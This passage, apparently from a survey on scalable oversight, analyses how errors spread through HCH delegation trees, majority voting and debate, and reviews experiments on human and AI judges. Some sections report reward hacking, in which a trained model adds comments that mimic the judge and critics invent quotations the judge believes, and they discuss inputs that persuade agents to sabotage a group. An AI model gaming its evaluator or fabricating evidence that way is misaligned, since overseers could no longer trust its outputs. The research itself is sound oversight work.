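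Christiano considers HCH the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment". HCH cannot be wrong when it is used as a definition, just as the human-judgement oracle in the debate theorems cannot, but it can be wrong when it is used to find out whether clause 412 is dangerous. Christiano hopes that trained approximations will stay in line with the person's judgement, at least if the person is "suitably prudent and wise". A more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

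### The guarantee is an induction

Suppose that three conditions hold:

- Hugh answers every leaf question correctly.
- Whenever Hugh splits a question and gets correct subanswers, Hugh combines them into a correct answer.
- Every chain of subquestions ends after finitely many steps.

The answers at the bottom are then correct, so the answers one level up are correct, and so on up to the main question.

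The third condition fails if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, because no copy ever does any work. A commenter on Christiano's post raised another possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy returned it, each would be doing what Hugh would do after reading it, so the definition of HCH would still hold. Christiano agreed that HCH has more than one solution unless the chains of questions end, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. One remedy is for Hugh to ask only questions smaller than the one he received.

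The first two conditions leave no room for mistakes. Suppose instead that at every node, Hugh makes a mistake with probability at most δ even when all the subanswers are right. Let b be the number of subquestions per question, and let e(n) be the chance of a wrong answer to a question with n levels of delegation below it. The answer can be wrong only if Hugh makes a mistake or at least one of the b subanswers is wrong, so

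e(n) ≤ δ + b × e(n − 1), with e(0) ≤ δ.

The bound therefore equals δ times the number of nodes. With three subquestions per question and five levels of delegation, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 nodes. If Hugh errs at one node in 1,000, the bound is 0.36. The actual probability of error is 0.31 if the mistakes are independent and any one makes the final answer wrong.

The bound does not require independence. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a similar result for a chain of reasoning steps in which each step may depend on the earlier ones in any way. The chance of failure at each step only has to be small in every situation the process actually reaches. To keep the total chance of failure over 364 steps to at most 10%, the chance at each step has to be below one in 3,640.

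People in larger trees must be much more careful. Christiano guessed that HCH with ten levels, ten subquestions per question and one day of thought per person might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. This tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, so the bound stays below 10% only if each person errs less than once in 11 billion days of work.

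### Asking each question three times

Repetition can stop this growth. Suppose Hugh puts each subquestion to three copies whose errors are independent, and uses the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability e, two particular copies are both wrong with probability e². There are three such pairs, so the majority is wrong with probability at most 3e². With b subquestions, the bound becomes

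e(n) ≤ δ + 3b × e(n − 1)².

The error stops growing if it reaches a level e that reproduces itself, meaning e = δ + 3be². This equation has a real solution only if δ is at most 1/(12b), which is about 2.8% for b = 3 and 0.8% for b = 10.

| Chance of a mistake at each node | Five levels, each question asked once | Five levels, three copies | Twenty levels, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
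| 2% | No guarantee | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 3% | No guarantee | 5.2% | 52% |

The table gives upper bounds for b = 3. Below the threshold, the depth of the tree hardly affects the bound. Just above it, the bound rises slowly at first and then quickly, and after 21 levels it guarantees nothing. With five copies instead of three, the threshold rises from 2.8% to 7%.

Even when δ is far below the threshold, the final answer is wrong with probability about δ, because nobody checks the person who combines the last set of answers. The developer could have three people do this step and vote, but then the vote count would be unchecked.

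This protection requires much more human work. When every copy also puts each of its questions to three copies, the number of nodes grows ninefold per level instead of threefold, so the tree with five levels needs 66,430 human answers instead of 364. Christiano's tree for general relativity would need about 20 trillion days of work.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

This calculation closely follows the 1956 method for building reliable circuits that also inspired the majority votes in the June 2025 version of prover-estimator debate. In the lectures behind that method, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) considered a basic part that outputs the majority of three yes-or-no signals, but gives the wrong output with probability ε. If each incoming signal is wrong with probability at most η, the output is wrong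 with probability at most ε + 3η, which is the bound for a tree with three subquestions per question. If the three signals are independent and should all agree, as in a vote among three copies, the bound falls to ε + 3η².

Von Neumann's remedy was to build every section of the machine in triplicate and take a majority vote of the three results. The parts that take the vote can fail too. In the most favourable case, where the parts only vote, errors stay under control if each part fails less than 1/6 of the time. For a whole machine, his construction needs parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time, or at most 0.41% of the time for a final error rate of 2%.

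The same thing happens in a delegation tree if a fallible person has to identify the majority answer. With b = 3 and an error chance of δ per count, the equation becomes e = 4δ + 9e², and the threshold falls from 2.8% to 0.69%. This is close to von Neumann's figure, and the small difference comes from terms the simpler equation ignores. A computer can count yes-or-no answers without error, but a person may have to judge whether three written answers agree.

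Von Neumann wrote that the 0.73% limit has "no absolute significance". According to *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018), later researchers found the exact thresholds for parts with any odd number of inputs. Other limits apply to every design. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains a theorem by Evans and Schulman about how much information survives each unreliable part. It implies that if parts with three inputs err independently at least 21.2% of the time, any result that depends on 1,000 inputs is wrong at least 48% of the time. The same limit applies to a tree of people who each combine three yes-or-no subanswers into one answer and pass it up.

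Von Neumann was also concerned about the number of parts required. Triplicating everything triples the number of parts for each step in the longest chain, so a calculation with 160 consecutive steps needs about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts. He therefore proposed sending each signal along a bundle of lines and repeatedly taking majorities of randomly chosen triples of lines. This multiplies the number of parts by a fixed factor, regardless of the calculation's length. In a delegation tree, the developer could collect 1,000 answers to every question and let each person one level up draw three of them at random for each subquestion. For a tree with b = 3 and ten levels, this takes 89 million human answers, while full triplication takes 3.9 billion.

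### A million steps without an error

Voting at every step can work very well with language models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, a small language model (GPT-4.1 mini) received a general strategy, the last move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept querying the model until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

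If the model is right with probability p and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the wrong answer wins about one vote in a billion. This gives a 99.9% chance of completing every move correctly, compared with practically zero without voting. The system did make all the moves without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

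The formula works only if p is above 1/2 or, more generally, if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. This was nearly always true of the puzzle, but errors were not spread evenly across moves. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the shared errors, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

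The experiment tests only part of what a person must do in amplification. The model's instructions contained the strategy, and the problem was divided into single moves beforehand, so the model never had to decide how to split a problem.

### Reliability amplification

Christiano proposed something similar for AI agents in 2016 under the name reliability amplification. It aims to combine agents that each fail with a small probability ε into a group that fails less often. An agent that fails may act as an adversary. Three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and all three then say which proposals they approve of. The group picks at random from the proposals with the most approval. The probability that two or more of the three are adversaries is at most 3ε², so the scheme works well if two good agents can usually recognize each other's proposals as good.

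Christiano intended to alternate voting with splitting questions. If splitting each question in three triples the error rate, and a vote turns an error rate e into 3e², then one round of both turns an error rate ε into 27ε², which is lower than ε whenever ε is below 1/27.

Voting on decisions is harder than voting on yes-or-no signals. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks one of the 100 at random. Two good agents will rarely give the same answer, and if they cannot tell good answers from bad ones, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. The agents also have to be about equally able, since a much cleverer adversary could persuade the other two or decide which of their proposals wins. Discussion takes time that they could have spent on the question. When one decision leads to another, choosing an agent's first step may commit the group to a plan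 that only that agent understands. Christiano answers that the agents would have to work out a shared plan, so that the others could continue if one failed.

The scheme also assumes that an agent's chance of failure is small on every input, because voting increases that chance on inputs where most answers are wrong.

### The same person at every node

In HCH, every node is a copy of the same person, so a majority vote among nodes does not correct an error they all share. If Hugh wrongly believes that clause 412 is harmless, three copies of him will all approve it. The majority votes proposed for prover-estimator debate have the same weakness, but they could at least include different people.

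To see how much damage this does, divide Hugh's mistakes into random slips, which a vote can correct, and systematic errors, which every copy repeats. If the copies also split questions in the same way, a systematic error passes through every vote unchanged, and the chance that one affects the result grows with the number of nodes, as if there were no votes at all. For b = 3, five levels and a total mistake rate of 0.1% per node, the bounds are:

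| Share of mistakes that every copy repeats | Bound with three copies per question |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 10% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 18% |
| All | 36% |

A recurring mistake on just one question in 10,000 therefore contributes far more to the bound than all the random slips together.

Von Neumann's calculation assumed that each part fails with a constant probability, regardless of its inputs and history, which he called "an unrealistic assumption". He also warned that in machines with feedback, errors may return to the part that made them and so be perpetuated.

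Training by imitation contains a loop of this kind. X learns the answers the tree gives, and those answers then help the human, or H′, produce the next round of training examples. Random slips tend to average out over many examples, but X can learn a regular mistake like any other pattern. If the human always approves clauses like 412, X learns to approve them in one step. Three copies of X are the same network, so a mistake X has learned will usually appear in all three answers, even if it began as a single slip by the human.

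H′ also makes mistakes of its own. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, it learned from 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm that played the human, depending on the task, while learning the tasks directly took tens of millions of examples. Needing so few calls is a large part of the method's appeal, but it means that H′ acts at far more nodes than the human ever sees.

Those experiments show little about how a person's mistakes would spread, because the hand-written algorithm made none and questions about basic facts always got correct answers. The errors came from the trained models. On one task, the system of H′ and several copies of X was slightly less accurate at depth n + 1 than X alone was at depth n, because several of X's answers had to be right at once.

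The hand-written algorithm did guard against bad subanswers by returning a question mark when they were inconsistent or inconclusive. To find the first step of the shortest path between two points in a network, it collected two suggestions, checked that each was next to the starting point, and if both were, used another subquestion to find which was closer to the goal. A careful person could do the same, but such checks find only errors that conflict with something else. They would miss the mistaken approval of clause 412, which doesn't contradict any of the other 999 answers.

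### Inputs that mislead every copy

Christiano treats inputs that mislead the human as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification. The aim is to combine people or agents into a group that is harder to mislead than any one member. An "attack" is an input that makes a member stop cooperating honestly, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Giving the same argument to ten copies of a member doesn't protect the group, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade them all.

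The proposed defence is to split the input so finely that nobody sees the whole attack. Christiano defines the complexity of a question as −log μ, where μ is the probability that a person who writes questions at random, partly by picking subquestions of other questions, would produce it. If any question above a certain complexity splits into simpler ones, and the simplest attack on one person is more complex than the questions left when the splitting stops, then nobody receives an attack. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on one person. Repeating the process with groups of groups might make the simplest attack more complex still.

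A subquestion is simpler than its parent if it could have come from many different parents. With 16 subquestions per question, nobody who sees a subquestion should be able to guess the parent with probability above 1/32, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information. "When did this happen?" easily meets this condition, because it could be part of a great many questions about history.

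One can partly test whether the simplest questions are safe. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and Christiano thought it feasible to check 100 million random questions for attacks. He was fairly comfortable relying on a tree that asks that many questions, but not on one that asks 10³⁰. Even the tree for general relativity would be too large for this test to settle whether its questions are safe. If one random question in 100 million is an attack, a check of 100 million questions has a 37% chance of finding none, yet a tree of 1.1 billion nodes with similarly random questions would contain about 11 attacks.

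Splitting a task into very small pieces also removes some of the human's abilities. Christiano's example is translation from French, which gets worse when no translator sees a whole sentence. In contract review, a phrase that misleads every lawyer might do less harm if nobody read the full clause, but a lawyer who sees only single words cannot use much legal experience.

Some mistakes may remain however much a question is split. If Hugh has a wrong intuition about a question that is already as simple as possible, it cannot be split further to correct the mistake. An argument might also mislead Hugh at every level, so that he finds the argument convincing, a summary of its reasoning convincing, and so on. Christiano was unsure whether to call such an argument wrong at all. He later added that the splitting procedure cannot work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

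### Errors in the full computation

Geoffrey Irving separates the human's errors from the errors of training. Irving describes amplification and debate as faster ways to evaluate a large computation that one could in principle carry out in full by taking every branch. Safety then requires that all perturbations of the full computation (versions with some errors in them) are safe, and that training produces one of them. Systematic human bias threatens the first condition.

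The first condition is easier to meet if more errors are allowed. In the tree of 364 nodes, with independent mistakes at an average rate of one per 1,000 nodes, the chance of at least one mistake is 31%. If the final answer stays correct despite any single mistake, only two or more can make it wrong, and the chance of that many is 5%. If it stays correct despite any two, the chance of enough mistakes to make it wrong falls to 0.6%. One mistake is enough to undermine a claim that every clause is acceptable, but a claim with a wide margin may hold despite many.

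If Hugh consistently misjudges one type of question, and 12 of the 243 leaf questions are of that type, the full computation has to be safe with all 12 answers wrong at once. The designer can try to limit such groups of errors when choosing the computation. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* lists several of these choices, including whether to use counterarguments and when to consult the human. For clause 412, the designer might add a question about how a hostile client could use the clause to the question of whether it is acceptable. This helps only if Hugh can answer the added question correctly when he misjudges the original one.

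## What experiments show about the errors judges make

In experiments, the mistakes of human and AI judges are mostly biased in one direction. Judges approve too many answers and tend to keep their initial beliefs. These errors fit the biased Boltzmann judge better than a judge whose mistakes are independent. The evidence is indirect because most studies report little more than accuracy, and a biased judge can be as accurate as an unbiased one.

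### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In 2022, debates of one or two turns failed to help people answer questions about long texts. But a year later, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The experts could read the text, but the judges could not.

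*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the experts. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. But in consultancy, where nobody argued the other side, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

But when the judge can't read the text, a debater who quotes the decisive passage gives the judge a fact they lacked. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the text, which suggests that some of the advantage came from passing on evidence. In 2024, a team led by Zachary Kenton tested AI judges who could see everything the debaters saw, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The contract example is closer to Kenton's experiment,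 because the human has the contract and lacks only the time or skill to check it all.

### People who know the AI's answer

A judge who always agrees with a consultant is right only half the time, because the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. Real AI systems are right more often, so agreeing with them is more tempting. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who knew the AI's answer and knew that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

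In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, questioned the chatbot GPT-3.5, and answered again. The chatbot's own answer was right on three of the four questions. Half of the participants also read its arguments for both answers before the conversation.

The participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, but the chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments did seem to help on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

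Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, can separate a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from the judge's general readiness to accept. It assumes that each answer seems plausible to some degree, that right answers seem more plausible on average, and that the judge accepts any answer above a certain threshold. If the judge accepts a share H of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, the judge's sensitivity is

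d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is −(z(H) + z(F))/2, and a negative value means that the judge leans towards accepting.

Each participant faced one question on which the chatbot was wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. F was therefore about 63%, and the overall accuracy of 71% implies that H was about 82%. These rates give a sensitivity of only 0.6 and a threshold of −0.6. The table compares the participants with imaginary judges with the same sensitivity but different thresholds.

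| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Neutral threshold | 62% | 38% | 62% |
| Most accurate threshold | 98% | 94% | 75.3% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 75% |

With so little sensitivity, no threshold does noticeably better than accepting every answer. The most accurate judge in the table approves 94% of wrong answers, which makes it the worst for soundness apart from the judge who accepts everything, so accuracy is a poor measure of oversight when the AI is usually right. Even the figure of 0.6 slightly overstates how well the participants did, because in 20 of the 72 cases the chatbot itself argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had earlier given the wrong one.

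The second study gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people who did the research without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants.

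Doing research made the participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a second group, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. They warn that the same could happen when a judge only guesses what the AI would say, for example when the question is whether a capable AI system is safe.

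The spread of the scores gives a rough idea of how much people's errors overlapped. If everyone without the list had independently missed 26% of the questions, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points, but the actual figure was 4. Scores can be this similar if people tend to miss the same questions, and these people had all seen the same wrong answers from GPT-4. The implied correlation between two people's errors is roughly 0.6, so a majority vote among any number of such judges would be worth fewer than two independent votes.

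This estimate is fragile. The scores of people with the list had a standard deviation of 6 points, about what independent errors would produce. But differences in skill widen the spread of scores, which can hide the narrowing that shared errors cause. Across both groups, people's log-odds for the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people, which also suggests that errors depended largely on the question.

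An earlier, more encouraging study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022 found that people who consulted a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations. On factual questions, people whose final answer was right had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those whose final answer was wrong. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

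They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and relied on the chatbot for the rest. That strategy works even if people can't catch a false answer, but it helps less as AI systems come to know everything that people know. Hard questions could also explain the pattern, since they lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. On reading comprehension, the number of messages made no difference.

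### Judges who start from a belief

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 people and ten little-known topics in science and technology. A participant might wrongly believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Participants first chose between two specific statements on their topic. They then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that defended an assigned statement. Afterward, they chose again.

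| Format | Belief about the topic | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 62% | 70% |
| Debate | False | 20% | 44% |
| Consultancy | True | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy | False | 38% | 34% |

The biased Boltzmann formula separates the effect of the evidence from the effect of prior belief in these figures. The evidence term, βΔ, is the average of the two groups' log-odds of being right, and the belief term, βb, is half the difference between those log-odds. Before the debate, the evidence term was −0.45, so the false statements seemed more plausible to people on the whole, and the belief term was 0.93. Debate improved both, raising the evidence term to +0.32 and lowering the belief term to 0.54. Consultancy hardly changed either term, but it raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%.

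After the debate, only 44% of the people who had started out wrong were right, so their initial beliefs still outweighed the evidence. If that figure held for every question, a majority vote among such people would become less accurate as the panel grew. But the group had only 45 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 59%. The 44% is also an average across topics, and debate may have convinced nearly everyone on some topics and almost nobody on others.

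The overall result needs similar caution. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, a statistically significant improvement. But 58% was 53 of 92 people, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. In another group, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after people read debates, and did not rise further after they discussed the debates with each other.

Combining the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate gave an accuracy of 62.5%, or 65.3% when more confident people had more weight. Three judges who are each right 59% of the time, roughly the average in the experiments that supplied these votes, would together be right 63% of the time if their errors were independent and 59% of the time if they made all the same errors. The study had too few groups to tell these two cases apart.

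After a debate, people's confidence helped predict whether they were right. The 28% of verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. A verifier could accept these confident verdicts and send the rest to other judges. This would be risky after consultancy, where people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

The order of speeches can also bias a judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) finds that when debaters speak in turn, the judge favours the second speaker. The paper also finds that AI debaters who can choose a side tend to pick the one that matches the judge's described personality over the one they believe. A judge's leanings can therefore affect which claims the debaters defend, as well as who wins.

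### AI judges and shared blind spots

Errors also matter when an AI model judges in place of a human. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people were better judges than language models in every format. Later studies found the opposite. In the debates studied by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

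An AI judge's accuracy after a debate may mostly reflect what the model already knew. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 85% of the time before any debate and 79% afterwards, a fall that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. A developer who used Claude Sonnet 4 to predict how people react to a debate could get even the direction of the effect wrong.

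Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer can check. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The table shows how debate changed the judge's score compared with consultancy and, when the judge's verdict was correct, how often it had checked the solution itself.

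| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

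With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points. In the last two rows, the judges often summarized the critic's speech instead of testing it. These judges also had little to gain from listening to the critics, who were no better than the judges at recognizing wrong solutions. Versions without rebuttals did just as well, so nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first speech.

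The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. It depends on both the judge's sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge's threshold for accepting. If half of the solutions are right and two judges guess at random, one who accepts half of them scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% scores 0.40. Debate could therefore raise the score just by making a judge less ready to accept. But on the three successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones, so their sensitivity must have improved.

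On those pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judge largely adopted the critic's view. The critic also made errors, mostly by approving wrong solutions. In every pairing, the critic and the judge came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors, in which case the critic would not help the judge catch them. A critic from another family might raise different objections, but Elasky and colleagues did not try one.

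*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested panels of AI judges that discussed a debate after some were told to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were right but in the minority gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while judges who were wrong and in the minority adopted it 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, made up of different models with different personalities, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58% to 64% but did not help the panels of identical models.

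The experiment varied the models and the personalities together, so either could explain the benefit. It also provides little evidence about how often AI judges naturally share errors, because the experimenters decided how many judges on each panel would start with the false belief.

### Errors that grow during training

A judge can become less reliable without changing, because the AI learns what the judge rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that were favourable. Averaging would have removed most of the judge's mistakes if they had been independent.

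Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less and less correlated with the truth. The model had learned to add comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. In terms of the Boltzmann formula, the judge was biased toward such comments, and training increased the effect of that bias.

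Training a critic alongside the solver kept the verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers. Accuracy also stayed high as training continued, which matters because a developer without known answers could not tell when to stop.

The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to such exploitation unless the rules restrict the players. Even with a limit, critics facing a weakened judge invented quotations, and the judge often believed them.

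When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to recognize wrong solutions when it gave the verdict itself. The theorems usually assume that an honest debater who knows the answer can win, but in this experiment learning to convince the judge was much harder than learning to find the answer.

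### Which parameters have estimates

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) calls the properties of human judgements used in AI training "strikingly under-examined". One gap is that these experiments measure verdicts on whole debates or solutions, while most of the theorems need error rates for the small questions at the end. Ought's experiments with single steps of an argument, a method called factored evaluation, came closer to measuring those rates, but the judgements varied widely.

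Variation in people's answers is not enough to identify the right model of the judge. People may disagree because each of them is inconsistent, or because each consistently holds a different view. An experimenter could tell these apart by asking the same person the same question again, once they have had time to forget their first answer. Neither the experiments by Recchia and colleagues nor those with 507 people included this test, since participants answered again only after receiving new information.

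Putting the same question to two people shows how far they share errors. If each is wrong on a share p of the questions, and they disagree on a share D, the correlation between their errors is

r = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p)).

Suppose people are wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, so the error rate p is 0.2. Two people whose errors are independent would disagree on 32% of the questions. If they disagree on only 16%, the correlation between their errors is 0.5. An experimenter can measure the disagreement rate D without knowing the right answers, but can't measure p that way, because people agree perfectly on a question that everyone gets wrong.

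| Quantity in the theory | How to measure it | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Random error of one person | Repeat a question after the person has forgotten the first answer | None |
| Bias compared with the pull of the evidence | Debates with known answers and judges with known beliefs | 0.54 against 0.32, from 92 people |
| Correlation between people's errors | Several people answering the same questions with known answers | Roughly 0.6, from the spread of scores in one group |
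| Share of questions the human gets wrong, ε | Known answers to the questions that trained debaters choose | None |
| Chance of carrying out a check correctly, c | A prescribed check with an AI trying to mislead the person | None for people |
| Effect of wrong answers on the final result, K or ρ | Change some answers and repeat the whole argument | None |

None of the experiments described here set out to estimate these quantities. The two figures in the table are rough calculations from published results.

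ε and c are hard to measure partly because it takes many trials. A person would have to answer 300 questions without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that ε is below 1%. The earlier example of random fact checks required fewer than one slip in 280 checks, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 840 checks without a slip. Wei Dai's objection about measuring ε also applies, because known answers are scarcest on the questions where people most need an AI's help.

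Most of these studies also used fixed lists of questions rather than questions chosen by trained debaters. The judge's error rate may be much higher by the end of training than it was before, as happened in the mathematics experiment, so the developer would have to keep measuring it as the debaters improve.
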